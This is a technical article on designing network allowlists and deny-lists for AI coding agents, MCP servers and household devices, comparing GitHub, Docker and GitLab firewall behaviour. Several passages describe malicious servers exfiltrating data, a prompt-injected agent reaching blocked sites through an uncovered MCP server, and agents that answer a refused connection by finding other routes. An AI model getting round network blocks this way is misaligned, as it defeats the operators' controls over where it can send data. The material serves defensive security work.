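Both policies are 80% accurate. Under Policy 1, the agent can't download attachments, and the refused connection shows up in a log, so someone will probably fix the list. Under Policy 2, every feature works, so nobody has a reason to check the list. But Policy 2 allows connections to paste.example, which accepts uploads from anyone, so a compromised server can send data there.

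Some surplus entries are also more dangerous than others. If Policy 2 had permitted docs.tracker.example instead of the paste site, it would be just as accurate but much less dangerous. Coarse measures of privilege similarly hide differences between grants. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), a Microsoft scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11.

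It helps to report over-permissive and over-restrictive errors separately, as *ceLLMate* (2025) does for a sandbox around browser agents. In that system, a model predicts from the user's task which web domains and policies the agent needs. Frontier models chose the right policies more than 94% of the time, and the evaluation sorts the failures into types that include these two.

### Attacks the container stopped, and attacks it didn't

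Bühler and colleagues tested enforcement with one malicious server of their own and 14 from two public collections. They don't report network results separately, but their case descriptions make it possible to partly separate them.

Network rules alone stopped the attacks in three tests. The researchers' own server could read a private SSH key but couldn't send it out, and a maps server and a weather server couldn't reach hosts outside their policies. File restrictions kept the first server from reading the key at all. Limits on files and shell commands stopped two more attacks. The researchers credit control over system resources for stopping another four, but don't specify which resource mattered.

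Five of the 14 public attacks succeeded. Two stayed within the policy. One of these contacted only a permitted endpoint, and the other misused a database that the server needed for its work. The other three acted on the model or on the server's own logic and didn't involve the resources that the container protects. The container enforced its policy in all five cases, but the policy limits only which resources a server can reach, and no layer checked what the server did with them. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) likewise describes the content of requests to allowed hosts as outside AgentBound's design scope. The remaining attack combined several methods, and the container could stop only some of them.

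The researchers conclude that the container stopped every attack that targeted system resources and went beyond the policy, which is close to true by definition. The outcome depends on whether the policy is right, and the tests made that easier to achieve. The manifests for the maps and weather servers came from their benign originals, and the researchers wrote the manifests for ten other servers by hand during testing. They did not test a manifest generated from code that was already malicious. Such code might contain the attacker's host, which a generator could list as a requirement.

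*NodeShield* (2025) is closer to that case. It infers permissions from source code and uses them to restrict what each package in a Node.js application can do. It could have prevented 66 of 67 attacks, but for packages that were malicious from the start, prevention depends on a developer reviewing the inferred permissions before adopting the package. One malicious update got through because the previous, benign version already had the file and network access that the attack used.

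### Documentation, source code and recorded traffic

An operator can build an allowlist from the vendor's documentation, the software's code, or the connections the software makes when it runs.

| Source | Hosts it misses | Unwanted hosts it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Undocumented or recently changed hosts | Optional hosts, including telemetry |
| Source code | Hosts chosen at run time, or contacted by libraries and child programs | Hosts for functions the task never uses, and hosts written into malicious code |
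| Recorded traffic | Hosts for rare events | Telemetry and malicious connections made during recording |

Few studies compare these sources for building host lists. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveys 39 papers and finds only one paper on network egress control. Most of the evidence comes from related problems, where the lists contain permissions or types of action rather than hosts.

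Documentation takes little effort to use and can cover functions that a short test would never trigger, such as an update, but nothing forces it to be complete. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads. Developers can list the tools that a skill may use without asking the user, but only 770 skills had such a list, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. Android developers, by contrast, requested more permissions than their apps needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute this difference to enforcement, since an Android app can't use a permission it never requested, while a skill's list restricts nothing. If they are right, enforced manifests for MCP servers would lead developers to list more permissions than their servers need.

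Even an honest document may not predict what an agent does with it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) tested 39 skills with an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 and recorded 144 commands. Of these, 50 (34.7%) had a type of consequence that appeared in no code block of the skill's document. Those 50 commands came from only 14 of the 39 skills. The test compared commands with code blocks only, and the surrounding prose may have covered some of them.

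An operator can analyse source code before running anything untrusted, and the code contains functions a test might miss. But source analysis is less reliable for values that the program assembles as it runs. *A Hybrid Information Flow Analysis Framework for Android Hybrid Apps* (2026) recovered 444 web addresses and pieces of JavaScript from the code of Android apps, and running the apps added 662 more. Conventional analysers also need to be able to parse the programming language. In a set of deliberately vulnerable servers, the analyser in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) flagged both of those written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't parse properly. Running the JavaScript servers exposed all seven. AgentBound uses a language model, which avoids the parsing problem but not the problem of values that don't exist until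 run time.

*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of permissions derived from code with observed behaviour. Granite records and enforces the repository permissions that each step uses in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds. Compared with these recordings, a static analyser listed the right permissions for 33 of 46 job-action pairs, too many for 10 and too few for 3. Two of the omissions occurred because the action ran Git as a separate program. An MCP server that runs Git this way would contact a host that its own code may not name. StepSecurity's permission database, also derived from code, matched the recordings for 105 of 123 pairs, and its errors were split almost evenly between extra and missing permissions.

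Recording captures exact host names, including those that child programs contact. For the StepSecurity recording mentioned earlier, Kurmi (2025) had Copilot write a Python program that reads text from images (*Securing GitHub Copilot in GitHub Actions with Harden-Runner*). Once the MCP servers were running, the job also contacted two Python package hosts, a Microsoft package host and an Ubuntu archive. An allowlist built from this run would suit similar Python work but break a project that needs an R package. Recording also works for MCP servers. The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) logs the HTTP requests that they send to outside services.

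One recording shows only a small part of what software can do. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of network access in 31% of the skills they scanned, but when they ran nearly all of them in a sandbox, mostly once, they observed network client programs for only 10%. Recording also requires the operator to let the software connect freely. *NodeShield* warns that this can mean running malware without restrictions, and Moazen and colleagues note that any misuse during recording ends up in the policy. They advise developers to record trusted versions and review the result before enforcing it. Telemetry hosts can end up in the recorded list in the same way, so an operator should remove any that are in the deny-list T before using the list.

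For an MCP server, the best starting point is probably a recording of the hosts that a trusted version contacts, plus the documented hosts for functions that the recording did not trigger. The source code can help explain any host that appears only in the recording or only in the documentation. Moazen and colleagues argue that starting with too few permissions is safe, because enforcement refuses and logs any access that lacks permission. This is true of the missing permission itself, but an agent may respond to a refusal by trying other routes, as the agents did in *Permission Denied*.

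Unneeded entries don't cause refusals, so the operator has to look for them. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that runs a task with all the permissions, repeats it from the same starting files with one permission removed, and compares the results. Applied to hosts, this method would flag telemetry servers, because the task succeeds without them. It would also flag update servers, which a single short task seldom needs, so the operator still has to check what each host is for before deleting it.

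## Household devices: testing which destinations can be blocked

The manufacturer of a smart plug, camera or speaker knows which servers it contacts, but the owner usually doesn't. Coding agents later posed the same problem. A household device mostly does a few things that a script can check, such as switching on a lamp, so researchers have been able to block its destinations one at a time and test which functions stop working.

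### A list from the manufacturer

*Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) is an internet standard, RFC 8520, for turning a manufacturer's knowledge of its device into an allowlist. When a device joins a network, it sends out the web address of a Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) file, which lists the connections the device needs. A program on the owner's network, the MUD manager, downloads the file, checks its digital signature and may ask the administrator for approval. It then configures the nearest switch to enforce the list. The rules are removed when the device disconnects.

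In the standard's example, a light bulb may contact one cloud service. This is the rule for outgoing traffic, shortened and with most of the nesting removed:

```
{
  "cache-validity": 48,
  "from-device-policy": {
    "dst-dnsname": "test.example.com",
    "direction-initiated": "from-device",
    "destination-port": 443,
    "forwarding": "accept"
  }
}
```

One rule lets the bulb open a connection to test.example.com on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and a second rule admits the replies. The manager waits 48 hours before checking for a new version of the file. All other traffic is blocked by default except local name lookups and time servers, which the standard permits unless the file blocks them. The explanation under the original example names a different host, service.bms.example.com. In a real file, the same mistake could stop the bulb from reaching its service.

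The owner has to trust several parties. The manufacturer chooses the hosts and can include ones that only collect telemetry. Certificate authorities vouch for whoever signed the MUD file, and a rogue authority could make a substitute file look genuine. If a manufacturer's domain changes hands, the new owner may be able to publish files that MUD managers accept. A compromised device could also send the address of another product's file to gain that product's network access. Lear and colleagues therefore advise against giving extra access to devices that have not securely established their identity. Under the standard, the contents of a MUD file are suggestions, so the administrator makes the final decision.

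Manufacturers have had little reason to publish MUD files. Lear and colleagues acknowledge that developers gain nothing by describing a device unless networks would otherwise refuse it access. *Blocking Without Breaking* (Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues, 2021) tested 31 devices, none of which used MUD, and three years later most manufacturers had still not published the files. Even a complete file would not have shown how many of a device's connections its owner could do without, which was the study's question.

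### Blocking 119 destinations

The 31 devices fell into five categories, and the researchers chose one main function for each. Cameras had to show live video, and home appliances and hubs had to switch something on or off. Speakers had to answer a question about the capital of Italy, and television devices had to play a YouTube video. Scripts operated the devices through a phone app or a synthesised voice. Other scripts checked the result by comparing screenshots of the app or looking for the burst of traffic that normally accompanies the function. These checks were too unreliable for three devices, so a person checked the result instead.

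The researchers recorded which destinations each device contacted with nothing blocked. They then blocked one destination, usually by making the name resolver return a useless address, restarted the device and tried the function again. They ran this test at least ten times and accepted a result once 80% of the runs agreed. If the function still worked, they classed the destination as blockable and kept it blocked while they tested the next one. They left name lookups and time servers unblocked throughout.

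The table adds up the published results by category. Its last column shows how many of the blockable destinations were on Firebog, which merges many popular blocklists.

| Category | Devices | Devices with a blockable destination | All destinations | Blockable | Blockable and on Firebog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 6 | 5 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Home appliances | 15 | 4 | 32 | 11 | 0 |
| Hubs | 5 | 2 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
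| Speakers | 3 | 3 | 22 | 14 | 1 |
| Television devices | 2 | 2 | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| Total | 31 | 16 | 119 | 62 | 6 |

About half of the devices contacted at least one destination that could be blocked, and about half of all destinations were blockable. The destination count includes a host once for each device that contacts it, so the three blockable hosts shared by TP-Link's bulb and plug count as six. One entry is doubtful because the detailed results list api.amazon.com as both needed and blockable for Amazon's Fire TV.

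Every third-party destination was blockable. The researchers counted a host as third-party if it belonged to a company, such as an advertiser, that neither made the device nor provided computing services to its manufacturer. But most blockable hosts belonged to the manufacturers, so blocking only third parties would have missed them. Many of these hosts had names that suggest logging or diagnostics, such as device-metrics-us.amazon.com. The same manufacturers also had hosts that were necessary, so it was not possible to decide which hosts to block from ownership alone.

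For a week, the researchers ran each device's main function once a day with the blocks on, and all 217 runs worked. They also tested at least three more functions per device. The set of blockable hosts stayed the same for 28 devices, but five devices needed a host that their main function had not used. A Honeywell thermostat, for instance, needed a weather service to adjust the temperature to the weather.

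### What the blocklists missed

Firebog contained 6 of the 62 blockable destinations, the most of the four blocklists compared. The default list of Pi-hole, a program that blocks advertising and tracking hosts at the name resolver, contained four, Mother of All Ad-Blocking contained two, and StopAd contained none. Every match was for an Amazon Echo Dot, a Fire TV or a Roku TV. The other 13 devices with blockable destinations had none on any of the lists.

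None of the lists contained a host that a device needed, so N and T, as defined in the first section, had no host in common. An owner could have installed any of the lists without losing a tested function, but would have gained little privacy.

The figure of 6 in 62 may understate how well the lists cover telemetry, because it includes blockable hosts that may serve other purposes. The Samsung hub's only blockable host was fw-update2.smartthings.com, which appears to deliver updates and so does not belong on a telemetry deny-list. But the lists also missed diagnostics.meethue.com and log.eu.xiaoyi.com, whose names suggest telemetry. The comparison is from about 2020, and newer lists may do better.

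A single deny-list for the whole house would also have been a problem, because a host that one device can do without may be essential to another. Amazon's speakers need bob-dispatch-prod-eu.amazon.com to process voice commands, while the Fire TV could play YouTube without it. Anyone who adds that host to T for the television has to exempt the speakers. Operators with several agent tools on one network have the same problem if one tool's telemetry host is a host another tool needs to function.

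### Later studies: changing names and spare routes

Mandalari and colleagues repeated their classification over six months in 2020 and found no changes. *Can Allowlists Capture the Variability of Home IoT Device Network Behavior?* (He, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) found much less stability. The researchers recorded the traffic of 24 popular products in a laboratory in the United States, then permitted only the recorded destinations. Six products later stopped working in the same laboratory. When the researchers routed the traffic through Germany, 11 stopped working, partly because some manufacturers use different host names in each region.

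Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the two groups' methods. Mandalari and colleagues merged host names that varied from run to run into wildcards, which hides some changes. They also classified most destinations by testing one function, while He and colleagues tried to test all of a product's key functions.

He and colleagues then built allowlists from traffic that volunteers had contributed years earlier. Lists of exact host names broke many products. Lists of whole domains, in which an entry such as amazon.com allows every host under it, worked much better. With these, 17 of the 24 products worked normally, five mostly worked, and two failed. But domain lists allow more hosts than the products need, and an entry for amazonaws.com also allows servers that an attacker could rent.

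A deny-list can block some of the unneeded hosts that a broad allowlist entry lets through. If A contains amazon.com so that an Echo Dot keeps working when Amazon renames a server, T can still remove device-metrics-us.amazon.com, which Mandalari and colleagues found the device didn't need. The entry in T has to be a full host name because 12 of the 31 devices in the 2021 study used domains that contained both needed and blockable hosts, so denying a whole domain could have broken them. But a full host name stops matching if Amazon renames the host, just as a deny-list from 2025 misses Claude Code's newer telemetry hosts.

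De Keersmaeker, Van Boxem and colleagues (2025), in *The Forest Behind the Tree*, looked for connections that appear only after other traffic is blocked. They tested ten plugs, cameras and bulbs in 36 combinations of device, app and function. They blocked a traffic flow and, if the function still worked, looked for new flows and blocked those too, repeating this until the function failed or no new flows appeared. Of the 254 flows they found, 70 were absent from the recordings made without blocking. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the device or its app had at least one alternative route.

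Test conditions can affect which hosts TP-Link's plug appears to need. In the 2021 study, Mandalari and colleagues found that it needed only n-devs.tplinkcloud.com. They had put the phone on a different network from the plug to force commands through the internet. De Keersmaeker and colleagues had the phone on the same network, where it could control the plug directly, and they saw the plug contact that host only after they had blocked something else. Firmware changes may also have contributed to the difference. An owner who tested the plug only from the home network might classify the host as blockable and then be unable to switch the plug off from work.

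### Testing blocks singly and together

Together, these studies suggest the following procedure for any software whose functions a script can test:

1. Record the destinations over several runs with nothing blocked, and confirm that the function tests pass.
2. Restore the starting state and block one destination.
3. Rerun all the function tests, often enough to tell the effect of the block from an ordinary fault, and note any new destinations.
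4. Classify the destination as needed if the tests fail and as a candidate for blocking if they pass. Remove the block, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining destination, including new ones.
5. Block all the candidates together and rerun the tests. If they fail, test smaller groups to find the blocks that conflict.

The last step is necessary because a device may be able to use more than one host for the same function. Suppose a smart plug uses four hosts. It signs in at login.example, receives commands from either cmd1.example or cmd2.example, and sends usage data to stats.example.

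| Blocked | Does the plug work? |
|---|---|
| login.example | No |
| cmd1.example | Yes, through cmd2.example |
| cmd2.example | Yes, through cmd1.example |
| stats.example | Yes |
| cmd1.example and stats.example | Yes |
| cmd2.example and stats.example | Yes |
| cmd1.example and cmd2.example | No |

Testing each destination alone produces three candidates for the deny-list, but blocking all three would disable the plug. Mandalari and colleagues avoided this error by keeping each harmless block in place while testing the next destination. If they had blocked cmd1.example first, the next test would have shown that the plug needed cmd2.example. In the reverse order, they would have blocked cmd2.example and kept cmd1.example. The plug works either way, but it has no backup if the remaining command server fails.

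The task therefore has two possible sets N, each containing one of the command hosts. The safest policy permits both command hosts and denies only stats.example, which is in neither set. To find such a policy, the operator has to notice that the command hosts can replace each other, and cannot tell this from a list of passes and failures from single tests.

Testing every combination of blocks is rarely practical, since even the 14 hosts recorded for the Fire TV allow 16,384 combinations. Blocking all the candidates at once can make many of the other tests unnecessary. If the device still works, it should also work with only some of them blocked, because extra access rarely breaks anything. The operator has to search for conflicts only if the device fails this test.

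Updates need their own test because tests of other functions seldom involve the update server. Mandalari and colleagues suggest testing a user-initiated update like any other function, with scripts that start it and check the result. For automatic updates, they suggest lifting the blocks for a set period after a restart.

### From devices to agents

The procedure suits parts of an agent system that, like a household device, have a small set of functions to test. A coding agent's own program signs in, calls a model, checks for updates and reports usage, and an operator can write tests for most of these functions. An operator can do the same for an MCP server with a few tools. Blocking hosts one at a time should then show which ones the tested functions need, at least for the tested version and settings.

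The procedure is much less reliable for the commands an agent runs, because these depend on the task. Lear and colleagues excluded general-purpose computers from MUD, since a manufacturer can't foresee what people will do with one. De Keersmaeker and colleagues left out televisions and speakers because users can add apps with unlimited functions. Media-streaming devices were also the main exception to the encouraging results of He and colleagues. An agent with a shell is more open-ended than any of these, so a host that was unnecessary in the tests may be essential to the next project. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping a separate allowlist for each kind of project and adding tests when new kinds of work come up.

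The third-party rule doesn't work for coding agents either. The household devices didn't need advertisers and other outside companies, but a coding agent often uses package registries and code hosts that its vendor doesn't own. Blocking every third party would stop much of the agent's useful work and still allow telemetry to the vendor.

Agents also respond to blocks differently from household devices. A device has a limited set of spare routes in its software, and in every experiment De Keersmaeker and colleagues eventually stopped finding new ones. An agent can invent a route during the run, as the agents in *Permission Denied* did. If an agent completes its task under a block, a pass result doesn't show whether the host was unnecessary or the agent found a substitute, perhaps at a higher cost or with an older package.

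For agents, the operator therefore has to compare the connections, finished work and cost of blocked and unblocked runs. The model's choices also vary between runs, so a new host in the log does not prove that the agent was reacting to the block. The operator needs to repeat both kinds of run, and detecting rarer failures takes more runs. A substitute that appears regularly under the block needs the same review as any other entry before it joins the allowlist, because the agent chose it for being reachable rather than safe.

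## GitHub's agent firewall: removing blocked domains from an allowlist

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions and lets an operator write an allowlist and a deny-list in the same file. A maintainer describes a job in plain English, such as sorting new issues or finding out why a build failed, and the tool turns the description into an ordinary Actions workflow. The tool left public preview on October 28, 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. An Actions job has neither list by itself. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), everything in an action shares one trust domain by default, so a rogue agent can contact any host.

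### The rules in a workflow file

The network setting has an allowed field and a blocked field, and both accept single domains and named groups. A group stands for the hosts of one package system or service. The node group, for instance, covers the hosts of npm, Yarn and pnpm, while the defaults group covers basic infrastructure such as certificate checks and Ubuntu packages. A workflow without a network setting gets only the defaults group. In May 2026 these rules worked with the agent programs Copilot and Claude, and by June GitHub had added support for Codex and Gemini.

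An allowlist entry for a domain also covers all its subdomains, so `github.com` permits `api.github.com`. Writing `*.github.com` has the same effect, whereas in Coder's rules that pattern excludes `github.com` itself. In December 2025, GitHub Next, the GitHub group behind the project, instead described matching by exact domain or wildcard pattern. If the firewall's behaviour changed along with the description, an allowlist written then may now permit more hosts than its author intended.

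GitHub's example of subdomain matching mistakenly includes raw.githubusercontent.com among the hosts that github.com permits. That host belongs to a different domain, githubusercontent.com, so an operator who trusts the example may find that the agent can't download raw files. The sample deployment in GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives the host its own entry.

Blocked entries also cover subdomains. The firewall checks the blocked list before the allowed list and refuses any domain that matches neither. An operator can therefore allow a domain and block one of its subdomains, but can't block a domain and make an exception for a subdomain.

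### One configuration and its effective policy

Suppose an agent maintains a JavaScript project and needs npm and GitHub. The operator wants to keep it away from the hosts that receive Copilot's usage data. GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its list of Copilot hosts, gives collector.github.com for analytics telemetry and copilot-telemetry.githubusercontent.com for telemetry from Copilot clients. It also lists default.exp-tas.com, for experiments with clients. In May 2026, GitHub's *Copilot Allowlist-Referenz* still labelled that host as telemetry. Anyone who builds T from the newer labels might leave it out, although a new label doesn't show that the host receives different data. The example below keeps it in:

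```
network:
  allowed:
    - node
    - github.com
    - githubusercontent.com
  blocked:
    - collector.github.com
    - copilot-telemetry.githubusercontent.com
    - default.exp-tas.com
```

A real workflow would usually include the defaults group as well, and each agent program comes with a built-in list of hosts for sign-in and operation. Leaving those aside, the two fields give these results:

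| Host | Allowed entry that matches | In T | Result under A minus T |
|---|---|---|---|
| registry.npmjs.org | node | no | Permitted |
| api.github.com | github.com | no | Permitted |
| raw.githubusercontent.com | githubusercontent.com | no | Permitted |
| collector.github.com | github.com | yes | Refused because of T |
| copilot-telemetry.githubusercontent.com | githubusercontent.com | yes | Refused because of T |
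| default.exp-tas.com | none | yes | Refused with or without T |
| paste.example | none | no | Refused by default |

In symbols:

A \ T = A \ (A ∩ T)

The deny-list therefore affects only domains the allowlist would otherwise permit. In the example, the operator could delete default.exp-tas.com from the blocked field without changing what the agent can reach, but deleting either of the other entries would let the agent reach a telemetry host.

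A and T are sets of hosts, which the file represents with patterns. No line appears in both fields, so comparing the two lists as text would find no overlap. The sets still overlap because the patterns github.com and githubusercontent.com each cover a host that the operator has blocked by its full name.

### Is the deny-list redundant?

Under default deny, the deny-list T has no effect if the allowlist A contains only the hosts that the task needs and none of them is in T, because removing T from A leaves A unchanged. Leaving out T then saves some upkeep and prevents anyone from breaking the agent by adding a host it needs to the deny-list. In Claude Code, for example, a deny entry for api.anthropic.com would break the agent.

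But an exact allowlist is hard to write in Agentic Workflows. An agent that clones a repository over HTTPS needs github.com, and allowing github.com also allows collector.github.com. As long as the firewall filters by host name, the only way to allow github.com without collector.github.com is to block collector.github.com explicitly.

GitHub also steers operators towards groups of domains. According to the June 2026 reference, strict mode, which is on by default, produces a warning when someone lists pypi.org instead of the python group. GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* instead says that strict mode rejects the entry, along with any custom domain outside the known groups. Either behaviour encourages operators to permit more hosts than they may need.

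GitHub's recommended allowlist for Copilot's cloud agent has similar groups, and at least two of them cover telemetry hosts as well as sources of code or packages. The group for GitHub content includes *.githubusercontent.com, which covers the Copilot telemetry host in the example. The C# group includes dc.services.visualstudio.com, which receives data for Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service.

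An exact allowlist may later become broader. Suppose A contains api.github.com but not github.com, and T contains collector.github.com, which has no effect yet. A month later the agent needs a file from github.com, so a maintainer adds that domain to A. This would also have allowed collector.github.com, but the existing entry in T keeps it blocked.

Additions like this are a normal part of running the firewall. GitHub advises operators to start with the defaults group and add more groups when the log shows refused requests. For example, if the agent can't reach registry.npmjs.org, the log analysis suggests adding the whole node group.

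Vendors also change which hosts their services use. GitHub's *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent* (2026) announced that from February 27 the agent would connect to a different host for each type of subscription, instead of using api.githubcopilot.com for every customer. Operators with their own network rules had to review them. GitHub advises companies that restrict which subscriptions people can use on their network against allowing githubcopilot.com with a wildcard, although that would be the quickest fix. If someone adds the wildcard anyway, a deny entry for api.individual.githubcopilot.com can still block individual subscriptions.

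A maintainer may also disable the firewall while debugging. The agent can then make unrestricted requests, and the blocked field stops working too, because the same firewall enforces it. A copy of T in the company's name resolver would still withhold the telemetry hosts' addresses, but only if the machine running the job uses that resolver, as a company's own build server might. The agent could also reach any host outside T.

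In all these cases, T helps only if it already contains the right host. A short list of telemetry hosts for the software in use is therefore likely to help more than a large public blocklist, as the tests on household devices also suggest.

### How the firewall enforces the lists

The firewall puts the agent in one container and a proxy in another. Rules in the agent's container redirect web traffic to the proxy, even if a program ignores its proxy settings. The proxy checks the requested domain against both lists. More rules on the host machine drop traffic sent out by another route.

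This arrangement covers MCP servers that the agent starts in its container and any containers it starts on the firewall's network. The firewall drops all SSH traffic, so an agent can't clone a repository over SSH even when github.com is in A.

The firewall mostly fails closed. If the proxy crashes, the agent's connections time out. If the redirection rules never load, rules on the host machine drop the direct traffic. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could remove those host rules and open the network. GitHub accepts this risk because such an attacker could already read the job's secrets.

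Only the proxy checks host names. The other two sets of rules ensure that traffic reaches the proxy, and the host machine then accepts whatever the proxy sends. An unnecessary entry in A therefore lets traffic through all three enforcement points. GitHub's claim that an attacker must defeat all three to steal data is true only for hosts outside the allowlist.

### Filtering by path

The proxy normally filters encrypted traffic by host name without decrypting it. An operator can turn on decryption, which GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* calls SSL Bump, and supply a list of permitted URL patterns. For example, the pattern https://github.com/githubnext/* covers GitHub Next's repositories but not the rest of github.com. With decryption on, the log can record full URLs, which makes it easier to find out what an agent did on a large site.

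The gain depends on how narrow the patterns are. Another of GitHub's examples, https://api.github.com/repos/*/issues, has an asterisk in place of the owner and repository name, so it covers issues in every repository. To limit the agent to one project, an operator has to name that project in the pattern. The path check also doesn't examine what a program sends to a permitted address.

A broad host entry can make a narrow path entry redundant. Copilot's recommended allowlist, which accepts paths as well as domains, contains both www.microsoft.com/pkiops/crl/ and www.microsoft.com. Under Copilot's rules, the domain entry already permits the whole site, including that path. The list uses paths better for storage.googleapis.com, where it permits only particular buckets for Dart and Go packages.

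GitHub's network reference for Agentic Workflows doesn't state whether a domain in the allowed field overrides the URL patterns in the same way. In May 2026, GitHub published an example with github.com in the allowed field and a narrower pattern for the same site. Before relying on this configuration, an operator should request an address outside the pattern and check that the firewall blocks it.

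Decryption lets the proxy read traffic, but it breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate. A badly written pattern can also block connections that the task needs. To limit the damage from a stolen key, the firewall creates a new certificate authority for each run and deletes its key afterwards. The authority's certificate lasts at most a day, and only the agent's container trusts it.

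GitHub recommends decryption only where URL-level filtering is necessary. That seems right for this firewall, because blocking the host name is enough to stop telemetry sent to a separate host such as collector.github.com.

### Links in the agent's output

An agent can also send data to a site without connecting to it. For example, the agent may write a comment with a link whose address contains private information, which the site receives when a reader opens the link. The firewall can't stop this because the reader's browser makes the connection.

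Agentic Workflows therefore checks the agent's output too, and replaces links to domains outside the allowlist with the word "(redacted)". GitHub's own domains are exempt by default. The check still applies the allowlist to the output when someone disables the firewall.

Using one list for both purposes can widen A to include hosts that no tool needs. Suppose the agent's comments refer to a documentation site, and readers complain that the links are missing. If a maintainer adds the site to the network list to restore the links, the agent's tools can connect to it too.

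### Copilot's firewall

Copilot's cloud agent, formerly the Copilot coding agent, also runs in GitHub Actions but has its own firewall with different settings. The firewall is on by default and always permits the hosts Copilot uses to interact with GitHub. The recommended allowlist adds package registries, container registries, certificate authorities and browser download hosts.

In July 2025 GitHub let repository administrators add hosts, turn off the recommended list or disable the firewall. In April 2026 it extended these controls to whole organisations (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Copilot's code reviewer now has its own settings section with the same kinds of controls.

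GitHub's documented settings include no deny-list, so an operator can't enter A minus T directly. To block the telemetry host that *.githubusercontent.com permits, an organisation would have to turn off the recommended list and build a narrower one. Even that may not be enough, because the firewall might always permit that host.

When the firewall refuses a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, the page where people review its changes. The warning gives the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The command lets a reviewer see whether the request came from, say, a package installation or an unexpected script. The warnings help people find requests that shouldn't have been blocked, but a pull request without warnings doesn't show that the allowlist was narrow enough.

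### Traffic that neither list affects

Copilot's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that an administrator configures, and it has no effect outside the GitHub Actions environment. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and describes it as protection for common scenarios rather than a comprehensive security solution.

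Suppose a company allows only its own package server and turns off the recommended list. It also configures an MCP server that searches its issue tracker and sends crash reports to a monitoring company. The monitoring host isn't on the allowlist, so the firewall blocks any shell command that tries to contact it and shows a warning. The MCP server can still contact the same host, and no warning appears. Even if this firewall had a deny-list, adding the host to it would change neither result.

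Let U be the set of all destinations on the internet. Processes behind the firewall can reach A minus T, while the uncovered ones can reach U, unless something else restricts them. For the whole environment, the effective policy is therefore:

(A \ T) ∪ U = U

Improving either list shrinks the first set but doesn't change the result. The lists still protect against a careless shell command, but they can't guarantee that the agent's environment contacts only approved hosts. If an MCP server that the firewall doesn't cover can fetch any web page, a prompt-injected agent may be able to use it to reach a site that the firewall blocks for shell commands.

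Setup steps carry a different risk because they run before the agent receives its task. An administrator chooses them, so the agent can't add one during a job. But the steps often install packages, which may run code during installation, and a compromised package could send data to a host outside A.

The Agentic Workflows firewall covers more of these processes because it filters traffic from the agent's whole container. Its coverage ends with the job, though, and each job needs its own allowlist. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the product's read-only defaults and separate write jobs don't protect any custom jobs in a workflow, so an operator has to check each one's permissions and network access.

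GitHub's other controls also have limits. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) previewed a firewall that inspects package downloads for malware, but administrators have to configure coding agents and build machines to use it, and it doesn't protect machines that still download directly from a public registry. For Copilot on developers' own computers, GitHub (2026) offers a sandbox that can include local MCP servers where supported. An organisation that also uses the cloud agent therefore can't assume that an MCP server restricted on a laptop will be restricted in the cloud.

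To close the gap in the cloud agent, an operator can remove MCP servers that the work doesn't need and restrict the network access of the rest where they run. For setup steps, the limits have to apply to the machine or its surrounding network. The operator should then test the limits by sending a harmless request to a forbidden host from the shell, from each MCP server and from a setup step, since a blocked request in the shell doesn't show that requests from MCP servers or setup steps are blocked too.

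## Docker and GitLab: combining lists written by different people

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, one file contains both lists for a job, so whoever edits it can see how they interact. Larger organisations often divide the work. A security team may ban some hosts for everyone, while each project team allows the hosts its own jobs need. The hosts an agent can reach then depend on both what the lists contain and how the product combines them. Docker and GitLab both run coding agents in sandboxes and let several people write network rules, but don't give them all the same powers.

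### "Open" plus "Balanced"

A user who starts a sandbox on Docker's Agentic Platform can select several network policies for it, and Docker combines their allow rules. Two policies are ready-made: Open allows every host, and Balanced allows a curated set of hosts and services. According to Docker's *Network policies*, a sandbox with both can reach everything except destinations that a rule expressly denies. Balanced's list has no effect because Open's pattern, `**`, already matches every destination.

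Adding Balanced to Open does not restrict the sandbox, because Balanced contains only a list of allowed hosts. A default blocks other hosts when no allow rule matches, but Docker states that this default is not a deny rule, so any other policy can permit a host that Balanced leaves out. Many users would probably expect the combination to be stricter. Someone who adds Balanced is likely trying to restrict the sandbox, and a second safeguard usually does tighten the first. A laptop with its own firewall on a company network can reach only what both firewalls let through. The name "Balanced" also suggests a complete policy that allows the listed hosts and blocks all others.

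Docker's initial settings make the mistake easy. Docker marks Open as "Always applied", and users can't deselect such a policy when they launch a sandbox. A user who selects Balanced and changes nothing else therefore gets a sandbox with open access. To restrict it, someone first has to turn off the "Always applied" switch on a separate page. Even then the launcher remembers earlier selections, so Open may still be selected from last time. With U again standing for all destinations, the effective policy while Open is selected is:

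(U ∪ A) \ T = U \ T

The deny-list is then the only list that matters.

If no selected policy contains an allow rule, newer Docker accounts block everything, but older accounts, created before Docker changed the default, permit everything that no rule denies. On an older account, the first allow rule therefore blocks all other hosts, while each later allow rule permits more.

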